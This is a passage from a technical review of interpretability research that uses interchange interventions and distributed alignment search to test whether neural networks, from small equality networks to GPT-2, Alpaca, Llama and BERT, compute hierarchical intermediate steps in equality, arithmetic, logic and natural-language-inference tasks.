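Chance is 0.5. In layer 1 the both-equalities tree fits almost perfectly, while the first-object algorithm never gets past 0.55 in any layer.

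Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Memorization is unlikely to explain the scores, since even at width 32 a rotation has only 496 free parameters, far fewer than the number of training pairs. Reporting the best run is reasonable for finding out whether a good alignment exists, but it doesn't show how often the search fails to find one.

The table suggests that the search sometimes fails to find the best rotation. At width 16 and size 8, the both-equalities rotation passes nearly every test, and some of those tests swap only the left node. If both searches ran on the same trained network, that rotation would also be a nearly perfect solution for the left-equality algorithm. The separate search for the left equality reached only 0.90. A DAS score is therefore a lower bound on what the best rotation would achieve.

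### Equalities, or copies of the objects?

The perfect score at size 8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a layer 1 that merely passed along the sixteen input numbers could also produce it. Eight coordinates could hold w and x, and the other eight y and z. Copying the first eight from (D,D,E,F) into (A,B,C,C) would then give the later layers the input (D,D,C,C). They would output True, as the tree predicts, even though the network had not yet compared the two Ds when the values were copied. The same problem applies to size 16 at width 32.

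The small interventions are stronger evidence. If the layer only copied its inputs, a swap could turn a differing pair into a matching one only by replacing the whole difference w − x, which takes four coordinates at width 16 and eight at width 32. A smaller swap should then fail whenever the base pair differs and the source pair matches, which happens in a quarter of single swaps if matching and differing pairs are equally common. But swapping one coordinate per node gave an IIA of 0.88, and swapping two gave 0.97. This is what one would expect if the layer had already reduced each comparison to one or two numbers. In the hand-built network, one coordinate per node would be enough, because its later layers use only the sums |w − x| and |y − z|.

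The first-object scores are also evidence against copies. If layer 1 held w in a separable form, a swap could replace w alone and the output would follow the first-object algorithm, but DAS found no subspace where this happened.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then looked for the objects inside the left-equality subspace. They froze the rotation they had learned for the left equality and trained a second rotation within its subspace, using labels from the first-object algorithm. Half of the subspace was supposed to encode w. If it did, copying that half from (B,B,E,F) into (A,B,C,C) would change w from A to B, matching x, and the answer would change from False to True.

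IIA in this test was 0.50 or 0.51 at every width and size, so the subspace doesn't split into parts that carry object identity. The method can find such parts, since IIA reached 0.97 to 0.98 on a BERT model's representation of whether one word entails another. The researchers conclude from this contrast that the equality network encodes an abstract relation and "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

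This conclusion is broader than the test supports, because the test checked only for w. A subspace that encoded the difference w − x, but neither object on its own, would also have failed to split. Only the small interventions make that alternative unlikely.

Layer 1 does not completely discard the particular objects either, though later layers may make little use of what remains. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained networks of the same design and checked their internal activations on 1.28 million random inputs. No two inputs produced the same activations.

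The inner node can't be strictly True or False, because activations change continuously with the input and can't jump at the exact point where x becomes equal to w. At best, a layer holds a graded quantity with one value for identical objects and clearly different values for most other pairs. Two random vectors are rarely very close without being identical, so the accuracy test and the swaps provide little evidence about near matches. The finding that the network computes w = x holds for objects drawn at random.

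### Single neurons compared with rotated coordinates

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether the rotation was necessary by scoring two kinds of alignment that swap whole neurons. The first came from a brute-force search that slid a window along the layer and assigned neighbouring neurons to each node. The second started from the learned rotation and replaced each rotated coordinate with the neuron that contributed most to it, without using any neuron twice.

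| Best alignment with both equalities | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons nearest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Learned rotation | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The "nearest" alignment beats the "best" one in layer 1 because the brute-force search never tried neurons that were far apart. A complete search would have been possible, since at width 16 there are only 12,870 ways to split the neurons evenly between the two nodes. The brute-force figures may also be wrong, because the same nine numbers, for three algorithms at three layers, appear again as the brute-force results for BERT. One of the two sets is presumably a copying error.

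Results from Sutter and colleagues also support the advantage of rotation. They used a better neuron search, which added one neuron at a time to each node and chose the one that most reduced the error, but swapping whole neurons still generally gave the lowest IIA of the methods they compared. However, PLOT's near-perfect score with weighted groups of neurons suggests that the equalities are not hard to locate, as long as the intervention can change each neuron by a different amount.

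### Repeating the search with linear maps

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment at width 16, representing each object as a list of four numbers drawn between −0.5 and 0.5. Their networks answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. For the both-equalities tree, a third of the interventions swapped the left node, a third the right node and a third both. They trained each map on 1.28 million interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones, which avoids one weakness of the original table. They also did ten runs instead of three and reported the average score as well as the best.

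With orthogonal maps, the kind DAS uses, they found the same pattern. IIA for the both-equalities and left-equality algorithms dropped substantially by layer 3, while IIA for the first-object algorithm stayed around 50%. They also followed one network through training and found that the linear fit to the tree in layer 1 improved as the network learned the task. This fits the view that training creates the two inner nodes.

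Chang and colleagues also obtained a near-perfect DAS score on their own networks when they compared DAS with PLOT. The good fit of the tree therefore doesn't depend on one research group or one trained network. However, all these networks are small and learned from random vectors under similar sampling.

### Why the score falls after layer 1

In the original table, the both-equalities tree goes from 1.00 in layer 1 to 0.57 in layer 2 and 0.50 in layer 3. It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that the network drops the tree halfway through. Consider layer 3, whose activations feed directly into the output. The network compares its scores for True and False, and the difference between them is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. If a swap copies a linear subspace from the source input s into the base input b, the difference becomes

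$$D(b,s)=f(b)+g(s),$$

where g collects what the copied subspace contributes and f collects everything else. The network answers True when D is above zero.

When the left node is swapped, the tree predicts True exactly when the source's left equality agrees with the base's right equality. If the source's left pair matches, the tree requires D to be above zero for a base b₁ whose right pair matches but not for a base b₂ whose right pair differs, so f(b₁) must be larger than f(b₂). If the source's left pair differs, the tree requires the opposite, so f(b₂) must be larger than f(b₁), which contradicts the first case.

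At least one of the four combinations of base and source must therefore fail, so with balanced inputs, no linear swap in the last layer can score above 75%, whatever the network has computed earlier. A weighted sum can't compare the two equalities, so the network has to compare them before the last layer. Replacing the value of one equality in the last layer is then too late to affect the comparison.

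The hand-built network follows the tree exactly, but its second layer has the same limit. With L = |w − x| and R = |y − z|, one more ReLU layer can compute max(L − R, 0), max(R − L, 0) and L + R, and the network's score is a weighted sum of these. Swaps in the first layer pass every test, but swaps in the second can pass at most three quarters of them. The pass rate should therefore fall after layer 1 in a small network that computes the tree.

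The score of 0.50 in layer 3 is well below the limit of 0.75. This score would be expected if the layer retained only the final answer, because copying that answer from the source would match the tree's prediction half the time, and so would leaving the base's answer in place.

The calculation gives no firm limit for layer 2 of the trained networks, because another ReLU layer follows. The scores of 0.51 to 0.67 there could mean that the network has already begun to combine the equalities, that it stores them in a form no rotation separates, or that the search did not find the best rotation. Sutter and colleagues found that every layer fits the tree almost perfectly under flexible non-linear maps, but such maps can also fit networks that have learned nothing.

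Distances between activations support the first explanation, at least for the last layer. Sutter and colleagues measured how close the activations for different inputs come to each other and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

| Smallest distance between two inputs | Raw input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the same two equality values | 0.085 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
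| with different equality values | 0.16 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| with different answers | 0.17 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.089 |

Inputs with different answers always have different equality values, so the third row describes a subset of the pairs in the second. The smallest distances in the two rows are almost equal in the raw input, but in layer 3 the third row's is about six times the second's. In that layer, the closest pairs in the second row must therefore share an answer, as (A,A,B,B) and (A,B,C,D) do. Through the layers, the network moves inputs with different answers apart, while some inputs with the same answer but different inner equalities stay close together. One would expect this if the network were replacing the two equalities with the result of comparing them.

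## Do language models work through nested arithmetic and logic one step at a time?

The equality networks had only three layers and learned a single task from random vectors. Language models have many more layers in which intermediate results could form, and in arithmetic those results are easy to name. The sum 4 + 2 + 8, for example, has several trees, because one can add any two of the numbers first.

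### Adding three numbers

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) looked for these trees in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. They first fine-tuned the model (trained it further) until it could add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 without error. They then wrote down seven algorithms, each with one inner node. This node holds one of the three numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three, and the last step adds any numbers not yet included.

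Suppose the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source input is 3 + 9 + 6. Without a swap, the answer is 14.

| Inner node | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 6 | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| X + Y | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| X + Z | 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| X + Y + Z | 18 | 18 |

All seven predictions differ from each other and from 14. Chance matches are also much rarer than in a yes-or-no task. Over all pairs of inputs, if a location had no influence on the output, the output after a swap would match the prediction for X in 10% of cases and the prediction for X + Y in 6.7%.

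Pîslar and colleagues searched each layer's activations at all six token positions together, a total of 4,608 numbers. A full rotation matrix for that many dimensions would have 21 million entries, so they learned only the directions assigned to the node. Their results were stable across intervention sizes of 64, 128 and 256.

At size 256, swapping X, Y or Z alone worked well up to layer 4. The transition between layers 4 and 11 was gradual. In those layers, the sums of two numbers reached intermediate IIA, and X + Y scored higher than Y + Z or X + Z. By layer 11, only swaps of the full sum still worked.

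As with the equality networks, a high score for X + Y could come from copies of the inputs, since copying 3 and 9 has the same effect as copying 12, and even 64 directions can easily hold two small numbers. Better evidence would be a layer where swaps of X + Y succeed, swaps of X or Y alone fail, and swaps of Z alone still succeed. The middle layers partly fit this pattern, since X + Y and Z scored higher there than the other candidates. But neither fitted accurately, so the model has no clear stage at which it has finished computing X + Y and not yet used Z.

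Pîslar and colleagues suggest that X + Y is ahead because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right. It can start computing X + Y at the position of Y, before it has access to Z.

Single-number swaps fail at layer 11, so GPT-2 small has evidently merged X, Y and Z by that point. A network could in principle keep them in separate directions right up to the output, because a weighted sum can add them there. In the last layer of the equality networks, by contrast, swaps of one equality had to fail, because a weighted sum cannot compare two truth values.

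The full-sum algorithm had perfect IIA at every layer. Its last step just returns the value of the node, so the algorithm predicts only that the swapped model will give the source input's answer. Copying the whole layer would produce that answer at any depth, and so would copying X, Y and Z separately before any addition. The perfect score shows that 256 directions are enough to carry everything about the input that affects the answer. It doesn't show how the model gets from the numbers to their sum, which is why Pîslar and colleagues call the algorithm trivial.

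### Different trees for different inputs

Because IIA is an average, it doesn't show which inputs an algorithm gets wrong. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds in both directions. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap breaks up a set. They allow some failures and let different inputs follow different algorithms.

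Their combined model divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own inner node. In one example, the model adds X + Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y + Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and uses the trivial algorithm when X is larger. They define the strength of such a hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm, which is 60% here. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect IIA but zero strength, while assigning every input to X + Y gives full strength but lowers IIA to what that tree achieves alone.

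In practice the groups come from the swaps, not from a rule about X:

1. For each algorithm, swap every pair of inputs in both directions and record whether neither, one or both swaps succeed.
2. Rank the inputs by how often their swaps succeed, and add them to a group in that order while the group's IIA stays at or above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
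4. Leave any remaining inputs to the trivial algorithm.

Pîslar and colleagues applied this to layer 7, in the middle of the transition, with IIA thresholds of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At the high thresholds, combining X or Y with X + Y explained more of the 1,000 inputs than any of those algorithms alone. Combining Z with Y + Z or with X + Z also helped, and combining all the candidates explained the most. At 80%, combining algorithms no longer had an advantage.

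These results fit the idea that at layer 7 the model has already added two of the numbers for some inputs and not for others. But the method chooses the groups by looking at which swaps succeeded, so the combined model fits better partly because it is more flexible. The method also scores only swaps within a group, so if two groups each hold half the inputs, it leaves out the half of all pairs that have one input in each group.

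### Nested logic with 64 inputs

The second task has real nesting. The input is a formula

$$\mathrm{OP}_1\big(\mathrm{OP}_2(X)\;B\;\mathrm{OP}_3(Y)\big),$$

where X and Y are truth values, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it alone. There are 64 such formulas. Pîslar and colleagues again fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it made no errors.

One tree works from the inside out. It computes X′ = OP₂(X) and Y′ = OP₃(Y), combines them with B to get Q, and then applies OP₁ to Q. The other tree uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer negation inwards, so that "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y". Its inner nodes include V = OP₁(X′), which is X′ with the outer operator already applied.

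A swap can distinguish X′ from V. Suppose the base input has no outer negation, X′ is False, Y′ is True and B is "and". Its answer is then False. Suppose the source input has an outer negation and X′ is True, which makes V False. Copying X′ from the source into the base gives "True and True", so the answer should change to True. Copying V instead replaces False with False, so the answer should stay False.

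Pîslar and colleagues tested each node separately, at size 256, and concentrated on layer 10, where the scores began to differ. X′ fitted better at that layer than the raw input X. At an IIA of 100%, no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs. Combining X′ with either X or OP₂ raised the share to 75%, and combining OP₂ with V raised it to 88%.

The first two of these shares are weaker evidence than they seem. Swapping X between the 32 inputs where X is True should never change the answer, so even a location with no influence on the output passes every swap. With such a location, one algorithm can explain half of the inputs perfectly. Among the other 32 inputs, 16 have the same value of X′, and a second algorithm can explain those in the same way. Together, the two algorithms can explain 48 of the 64 inputs, or exactly 75%, so only the 88% is above this baseline.

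Lowering the threshold does not help, because for X, X′ and V, a location with no influence already scores 75% over all 64 inputs, only slightly below a threshold of 80%. The arithmetic results are harder to dismiss, because at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs could be assigned to one algorithm in this way.

The Boolean search also had a great deal of freedom, with about 2.9 million free parameters in each alignment (15 tokens at size 256). The training set had 4,096 examples, as many as there are ordered pairs of the 64 inputs, so most of the pairs used to build the groups had probably appeared in training. Working step by step here would mean using X′ to compute Q, and separate tests of X′ and Q would not show that the model does this, even with a better test set.

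### A price range in Alpaca

In an earlier experiment, Wu and colleagues, who introduced Boundless DAS, found a small logical tree in Alpaca, a larger model that they had not trained for the task. They instructed Alpaca to say yes only if a price was between two limits. With limits of $1.30 and $8.55, for example, the right answer for $3.50 is yes. Alpaca answered 85% of such questions correctly. The researchers reported that in 2023 it was hard to find any task with intermediate steps that open models of 7 to 30 billion parameters could do well.

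The natural tree resembles the one for hierarchical equality. One inner node records whether the price is above the lower limit, another records whether it is below the upper limit, and the last step checks that both are true. Wu and colleagues compared this tree with three others. The table gives the best IIA across all the layers and positions they searched, along with the approximate score for a random rotation.

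| Algorithm | What it stores along the way | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | both comparisons | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | the middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

These hypotheses can predict different answers after a swap. Suppose the base input is 1.50 dollars with limits of 2.50 and 7.50, and the source input is 9.50 dollars with limits of 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are no. If the swap copies the result of the lower comparison, the base input now counts as above its lower limit. It was already below its upper limit, so the answer should become yes. Copying the mid-point or the limits would leave the answer at no, because 1.50 is also too low for the source's range. Copying the price would leave it at no too,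 because 9.50 is above the base input's upper limit. The high score for the left boundary is therefore hard to explain by copies of the raw numbers.

The best alignments were around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and again at the last token before the answer. IIA dropped at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model makes the comparisons near the price and later copies the results to the last position.

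They then changed the questions and kept the learned alignment fixed. An alignment trained only on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. This suggests that the subspace holds the result of a comparison, not a fixed price threshold. IIA for the two-comparison tree was 0.83 when they put one of 20 unrelated sentences before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly, IIA fell to 0.71, though the pattern across layers and positions stayed similar.

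These checks matter because the search found an alignment even in a network with random weights. Its best score at any token was 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer, but it scored zero on every robustness check and in a second random network. The Alpaca result is therefore good evidence that the model makes two comparisons, though the tree has only one layer of inner nodes.

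### Which operation comes first?

Multiplication comes before addition, so a step-by-step solver given 2 + 3 * 3 computes 9 and then 11. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) studied such expressions in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They analysed the 4,401 of 8,547 prompts that the model answered correctly. They used both readouts, which only inspect the model's activations, and interventions, which change them.

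| Method | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into words as if it were the last layer | Readout | The inner result was the top word in 63.6% of prompts, in layers 16 to 27 |
| Probe for the inner result | Readout | Strong linear prediction in layers after the first |
| Probe for the order of operations | Readout | 100% accuracy on test prompts |
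| Two-dimensional map of the operator tokens | Readout | Operators cluster by position and by order of evaluation |
| Removing the attention output of one layer | Intervention | Removal in the first layer made 95.7% of answers wrong |
| Exchanging selected activations of "+" and "*" | Intervention | Some answers changed to the result of the wrong order |

The exchange of activations is the more specific of the two interventions. For 3 + 4 * 5, its goal is to change the answer from 23 to 35, the result of adding first. Exchanging the two operators would give 3 * 4 + 5 = 17, so an answer of 35 suggests a change in the order of operations. However, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues chose which activations to exchange by how much each raised the model's score for the answer 35, and they report successful examples without a success rate.

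Neither intervention replaces the inner result. A direct test would run the model on 2 + 3 * 3 (the base input) and 4 + 2 * 6 (the source input), then copy the product from the source run into the base run. If the model adds a stored product to the first number, the answer should be 2 + 12 = 14, which differs from the ordinary answers of 11 and 16. Without this kind of test, the 63.6% is evidence that the product is often visible, but not that the addition uses it.

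The visibility of inner values also varies between similar tasks. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied the logit lens to a Llama 3 model of the same size while it computed (x + 10) · 2 and (x + 100) · 2. The inner value's visibility depended on which number the model had to add, and when that number was 100, it varied widely between inputs. Across all their tasks, the model gave many correct answers with no visible inner value. The model may still represent such a value in a form the logit lens cannot detect, which is another reason to intervene.

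### When the inner step is visible but a swap does not move it

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide a case where readout and intervention disagree. They trained 10-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find one digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the position of the digit, counted from zero on the right, the answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

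For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the staged formula computes 16¹ = 16, divides 255 by 16, rounds down to 15, and takes the remainder modulo 16, which is 15. The networks answered 99.83% of new combinations of N and B correctly. Linear probes recovered the power and the quotient almost perfectly from the activations at the token for D. This is consistent with the staged formula, but probes could also recover both quantities to a substantial degree from networks with untrained weights.

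Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what they would have read on another input. If the answer positions used the quotient stored at that token, substituting the reading from an input with N = 100 and the same B and D should change the output from 15 to 6. The network kept its original answer every time when the two inputs differed only in N or only in B, but switched to the other input's answer in 99.84% of cases when they differed only in D. The route from this token to the answer therefore carries the digit position and nothing that depends on N or B.

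A wider search for the connections the networks need found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that meet at the answer positions. This rules out the most obvious place for the staged formula, but the networks might still compute a quotient at the answer positions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in written addition, where probes could decode a carry but neither Boundless DAS nor activation patching could reliably change it.

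### A sum inside a question about months

The clearest example of an inner step in a general-purpose language model comes from a chain of two operations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model could answer by moving directly around a cycle of twelve months, or by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February.

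They used DAS to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer at the last token of the question. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swaps of either input succeeded in more than 95% of tests. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, as one would expect if the model had combined the two inputs.

The stronger test swaps activations between different tasks. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, where the inner-sum hypothesis predicts the answer February. These swaps gave the predicted answer about as often as the model answers ordinary questions about months correctly. Copying in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition prompt, made the model output the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too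 high, such as 114 for 14.

This inner node is distinct from the final answer. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but copying them into an addition prompt produced different numbers. Even when the model got a question wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the swap revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases. Feucht and colleagues trained the subspaces on each task separately and never optimized them for swaps between tasks. This evidence makes the sum a much better candidate for a real inner step than the full sum in GPT-2 small, where a swap was predicted only to reproduce the source's answer.

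### Deeper nesting

A chain such as "add, then convert" has no branches, and the trees in Alpaca and GPT-2 small are shallow. ListOps, a benchmark for deep nesting, uses expressions such as max(2, 5, min(4, 7)), with further lists nested inside. Searches up to November 2026 found no interchange interventions on ListOps, bracketed arithmetic or deeply nested Boolean formulas in current language models, so deep nesting appears to be untested.

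Several recent studies come close to testing this. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removes directions and attention links to find out how a network matches each closing bracket to its partner. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) also tests bracket matching, by removing the directions that represent the list of open brackets. Both concern how a network tracks nesting, but a bracket string has no value to compute. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses Boolean formulas, but it asks models to write down the truth value of each part, so it tests the written steps rather than any the model may compute internally before it writes.

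Deeper trees would also need a stricter test than IIA on the final answer. In (2 + 3) × 4 − 1, the sum 5 feeds into the product 20, and the answer is 19. Replacing the 5 with a 7 from another input should change the answer to 27. To show that the change passes through the product, a researcher would have to copy the activations at the product's location from this altered run into a third run, such as (1 + 1) × 3 − 2, and check that the third run's answer becomes 28 − 2 = 26.

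## Do networks that judge inferences between sentences compute the meaning of each phrase?

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The answer is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" otherwise. The intermediate results are less obvious here than in a sum. Natural logic, a family of theories for reasoning directly with the words of a sentence, suggests comparing each phrase of the premise with the matching phrase of the hypothesis, then working out the relation between the sentences from the relations between the phrases.

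### The natural logic tree

Geiger, Lu and colleagues use Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning's version of natural logic, in which two phrases can be related in seven ways. Four of these are equivalence, forward entailment ("dog" and "animal"), reverse entailment ("animal" and "dog") and independence ("dog" and "pet"). The other three are for phrases that exclude each other, phrases that together cover every case, and phrases that do both.

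Words such as "not" and "every" come with rules that turn the relation between smaller phrases into the relation between larger ones. Negation reverses entailment. Singing loudly entails singing, so not singing entails not singing loudly. "Some" preserves entailment in both the noun phrase and the predicate, while "every" reverses it in the noun phrase and preserves it in the predicate. A short example has one quantifier and one negation:

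| Inner node | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | angry baker | baker | forward entailment |
| Verb phrase | sing | sing loudly | reverse entailment |
| Negated predicate | does not sing | does not sing loudly | forward entailment |
| Whole sentence (output) | Some angry baker does not sing | Some baker does not sing loudly | forward entailment |

An interchange intervention can target any of these nodes. Suppose this pair is the base input, and the source input has the premise "Every baker sings" and the hypothesis "Every angry baker sings". The answer to both is entailment, but the source's noun phrases, "baker" and "angry baker", stand in reverse entailment. Copying that relation into the base makes the noun phrase and predicate entailments run in opposite directions, so neither sentence follows from the other and the predicted answer is neutral. Copying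 from a location that carried only the source's final answer would leave the output at entailment.

### The test on sentences with two quantifiers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues ran the first large test of this tree on the Multiply Quantified NLI dataset. Its sentences follow a template with a quantifier, adjective and noun for the subject, an optional negation, an adverb and verb, and another quantifier, adjective and noun for the object. In one example, the premise "not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" entails "some baker does not admit no idea". The premise means that some sad baker fairly admits every odd idea, so some baker admits some idea, which is equivalent to the second sentence. When the two sentences have different nouns or verbs in the same position, those words are always unrelated in meaning, so the difficulty comes from the quantifiers, negations and modifiers.

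The experiments used the hardest split of the data, whose training set contains only the minimum a simple symbolic model would need to solve the test set. A classifier built on BERT scored 88% on the test set, while an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, scored 46%. Both had almost perfect scores on the training set. In earlier work, a network with the tree built into its architecture had scored 80% on the test set.

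However, Geiger, Lu and colleagues also trained BERT on phrases. For each pair of sentences, they added eleven smaller examples, each a pair of matching phrases such as "angry baker" and "baker", labelled with the relation between them. Without these, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The training thus taught BERT the correct value of each inner node when given the two phrases alone. It did not require BERT to compute those values when processing whole sentences, or to store them in any particular place, so the swaps could still test whether it did. But a positive result would not show that a network learns the phrase relations from sentence labels alone.

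### One node at a time

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested the tree one node at a time. For each node, they wrote a simplified algorithm with that as its only inner node and a last step that works out everything else from the remaining words. They then searched BERT for a matching location, meaning the full list of activations at one token in one layer. They did not rotate the activations, since DAS did not yet exist. For the object noun phrase, the candidate tokens were those of the two adjectives and two nouns, plus the markers that open the input and separate the sentences.

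At each location, they swapped activations between all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 inputs that the network had answered correctly. They linked two inputs if the swap gave the predicted answer in both directions, then looked for the largest clique, a set in which every input is linked to every other. Within a clique, the simplified algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

A location with no influence on the answer would pass every swap between inputs that share the node's value. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore counted only cliques with at least one pair for which the algorithm predicts a change. The table gives the size of the largest such clique for each node, as a percentage of the 1,000 inputs.

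| Inner node | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Subject quantifier | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Subject adjective | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Subject noun | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Negation | 21.4 | 0.7 |
| Adverb | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Verb | 11.4 | 0.4 |
| Object quantifier | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Object adjective | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| Object noun | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| Subject noun phrase | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Object noun phrase | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Verb phrase (adverb and verb) | 11.4 | 0.4 |
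| Whole predicate with its negation | 11.8 | 0.9 |

The evidence is strongest for the object noun phrase, followed by negation. At the best location for the object noun phrase, in layer 4 above the object adjective of the premise, all 146,306 swaps between different inputs in the clique gave the predicted answer. There is little sign that BERT computes the larger phrases further up the tree or the subject noun phrase, even though the subject noun phrase has the same form as the object noun phrase. In the first version of the paper, Geiger, Lu and colleagues wrote that BERT realised the approximate causal structure of the natural logic model. In the final version, they claim only that it realised "parts" of that structure, which fits the table better.

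Even this overstates the evidence for a tree, because the cliques for different nodes need not contain the same inputs, and no swap tested whether one node feeds into the next. Requiring only one pair with a predicted change is also a low bar for a set of 383 inputs. But the LSTM never exceeded 2.5% under the same requirement, so large cliques don't arise automatically. And because one failed swap breaks a clique, the percentages can understate how often the algorithm predicts BERT's answers.

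Geiger, Lu and colleagues also tested other groupings of words for the best node, which originally covered the four words of the object noun phrases (an adjective and a noun from each sentence). The alternatives left out one or two of these words or added another. None did better than the original 38.3%. Leaving out both adjectives lowered the figure to 8.8%, but adding the premise's subject noun lowered it only to 37.2%, a difference of 11 inputs. The test therefore gives good evidence that the adjectives matter but very little evidence about where the phrase ends.

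Probes could read the relation between the object noun phrases from nearly all the locations tested, but swaps identified only a few where that relation affected the answer.

These results don't show whether BERT has compared the phrases at layer 4. The location might only gather the four words, leaving the comparison to a later layer. As with hierarchical equality, copies of the inputs could produce the same test results as the outcome of comparing them.

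### An entailment node made of two words

Geiger, Wu and colleagues examined this possibility on a simpler dataset, Monotonicity NLI. In each example, the premise and hypothesis differ in one word, and one word is more general than the other. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The natural algorithm has two inner nodes, one for whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word and one for whether the sentences contain a negation. Its last step reverses the word relation if they do.

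They fine-tuned BERT until it made no errors on training or test sentences, then ran DAS on the marker token that BERT uses to produce its answer. The table gives the best IIA at intervention size 256.

| Algorithm | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and word entailment | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Word entailment only | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one word | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

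At layer 9, the two-node algorithm fits perfectly. These scores come from the training pairs, and the search had more free parameters than examples, so it may have overfit somewhat. But the number of free parameters alone can't explain the perfect fit, because a search with the same number reached only 0.67 at layer 7.

As the word-identity row shows, replacing a single word at layer 9 worked in up to 96% of tests. It should not have worked if that layer held only the result of the comparison. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then used their decomposition test from the equality network to look for one word's identity inside the entailment subspace, and IIA was 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment node was a "data structure" holding two words side by side.

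For example, suppose the base words are "mammal" and "animal" and the source words are "spaniel" and "dog", with no negation in either. Both pairs are entailments, so a node that stores only the result holds True in both runs, and swapping any part of it should not change the answer. If the subspace instead stores the two words separately, copying the half for the second word from the source produces "mammal" and "dog", and the answer becomes neutral. BERT's high score on such single-word swaps means that its later layers respond to the particular words in the subspace, so those layers must still make the comparison or repeat it.

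Overfitting is unlikely to explain the split. At intervention size 64, the second search reached 0.97 with only 1,024 effective parameters, trained on 10,000 examples.

So the perfect IIA at layer 9 shows that one subspace holds all the information needed to determine word entailment, and that BERT uses the information from there. It doesn't show that BERT has computed the entailment relation by that layer, since it may compare the words later. At layer 11, swaps of word entailment still succeed every time while single-word swaps drop to 0.88, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the decomposition test only at layer 9. The earlier study didn't apply such a test to the object noun phrase, so its best node could also represent a collection of words.

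### Tree positions in recent language models

A network can also represent the structure of a sentence without computing a value for each phrase. It could keep the words and record the position of each one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this idea on seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They approximated a model's activations h by the formula

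$$h\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b,$$

where f_i is a learned vector for a word, r_i is a learned vector for its role (its position in the structure), and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The matrix W and the vector b fit the sum to the model's own coordinates. Roles are what distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

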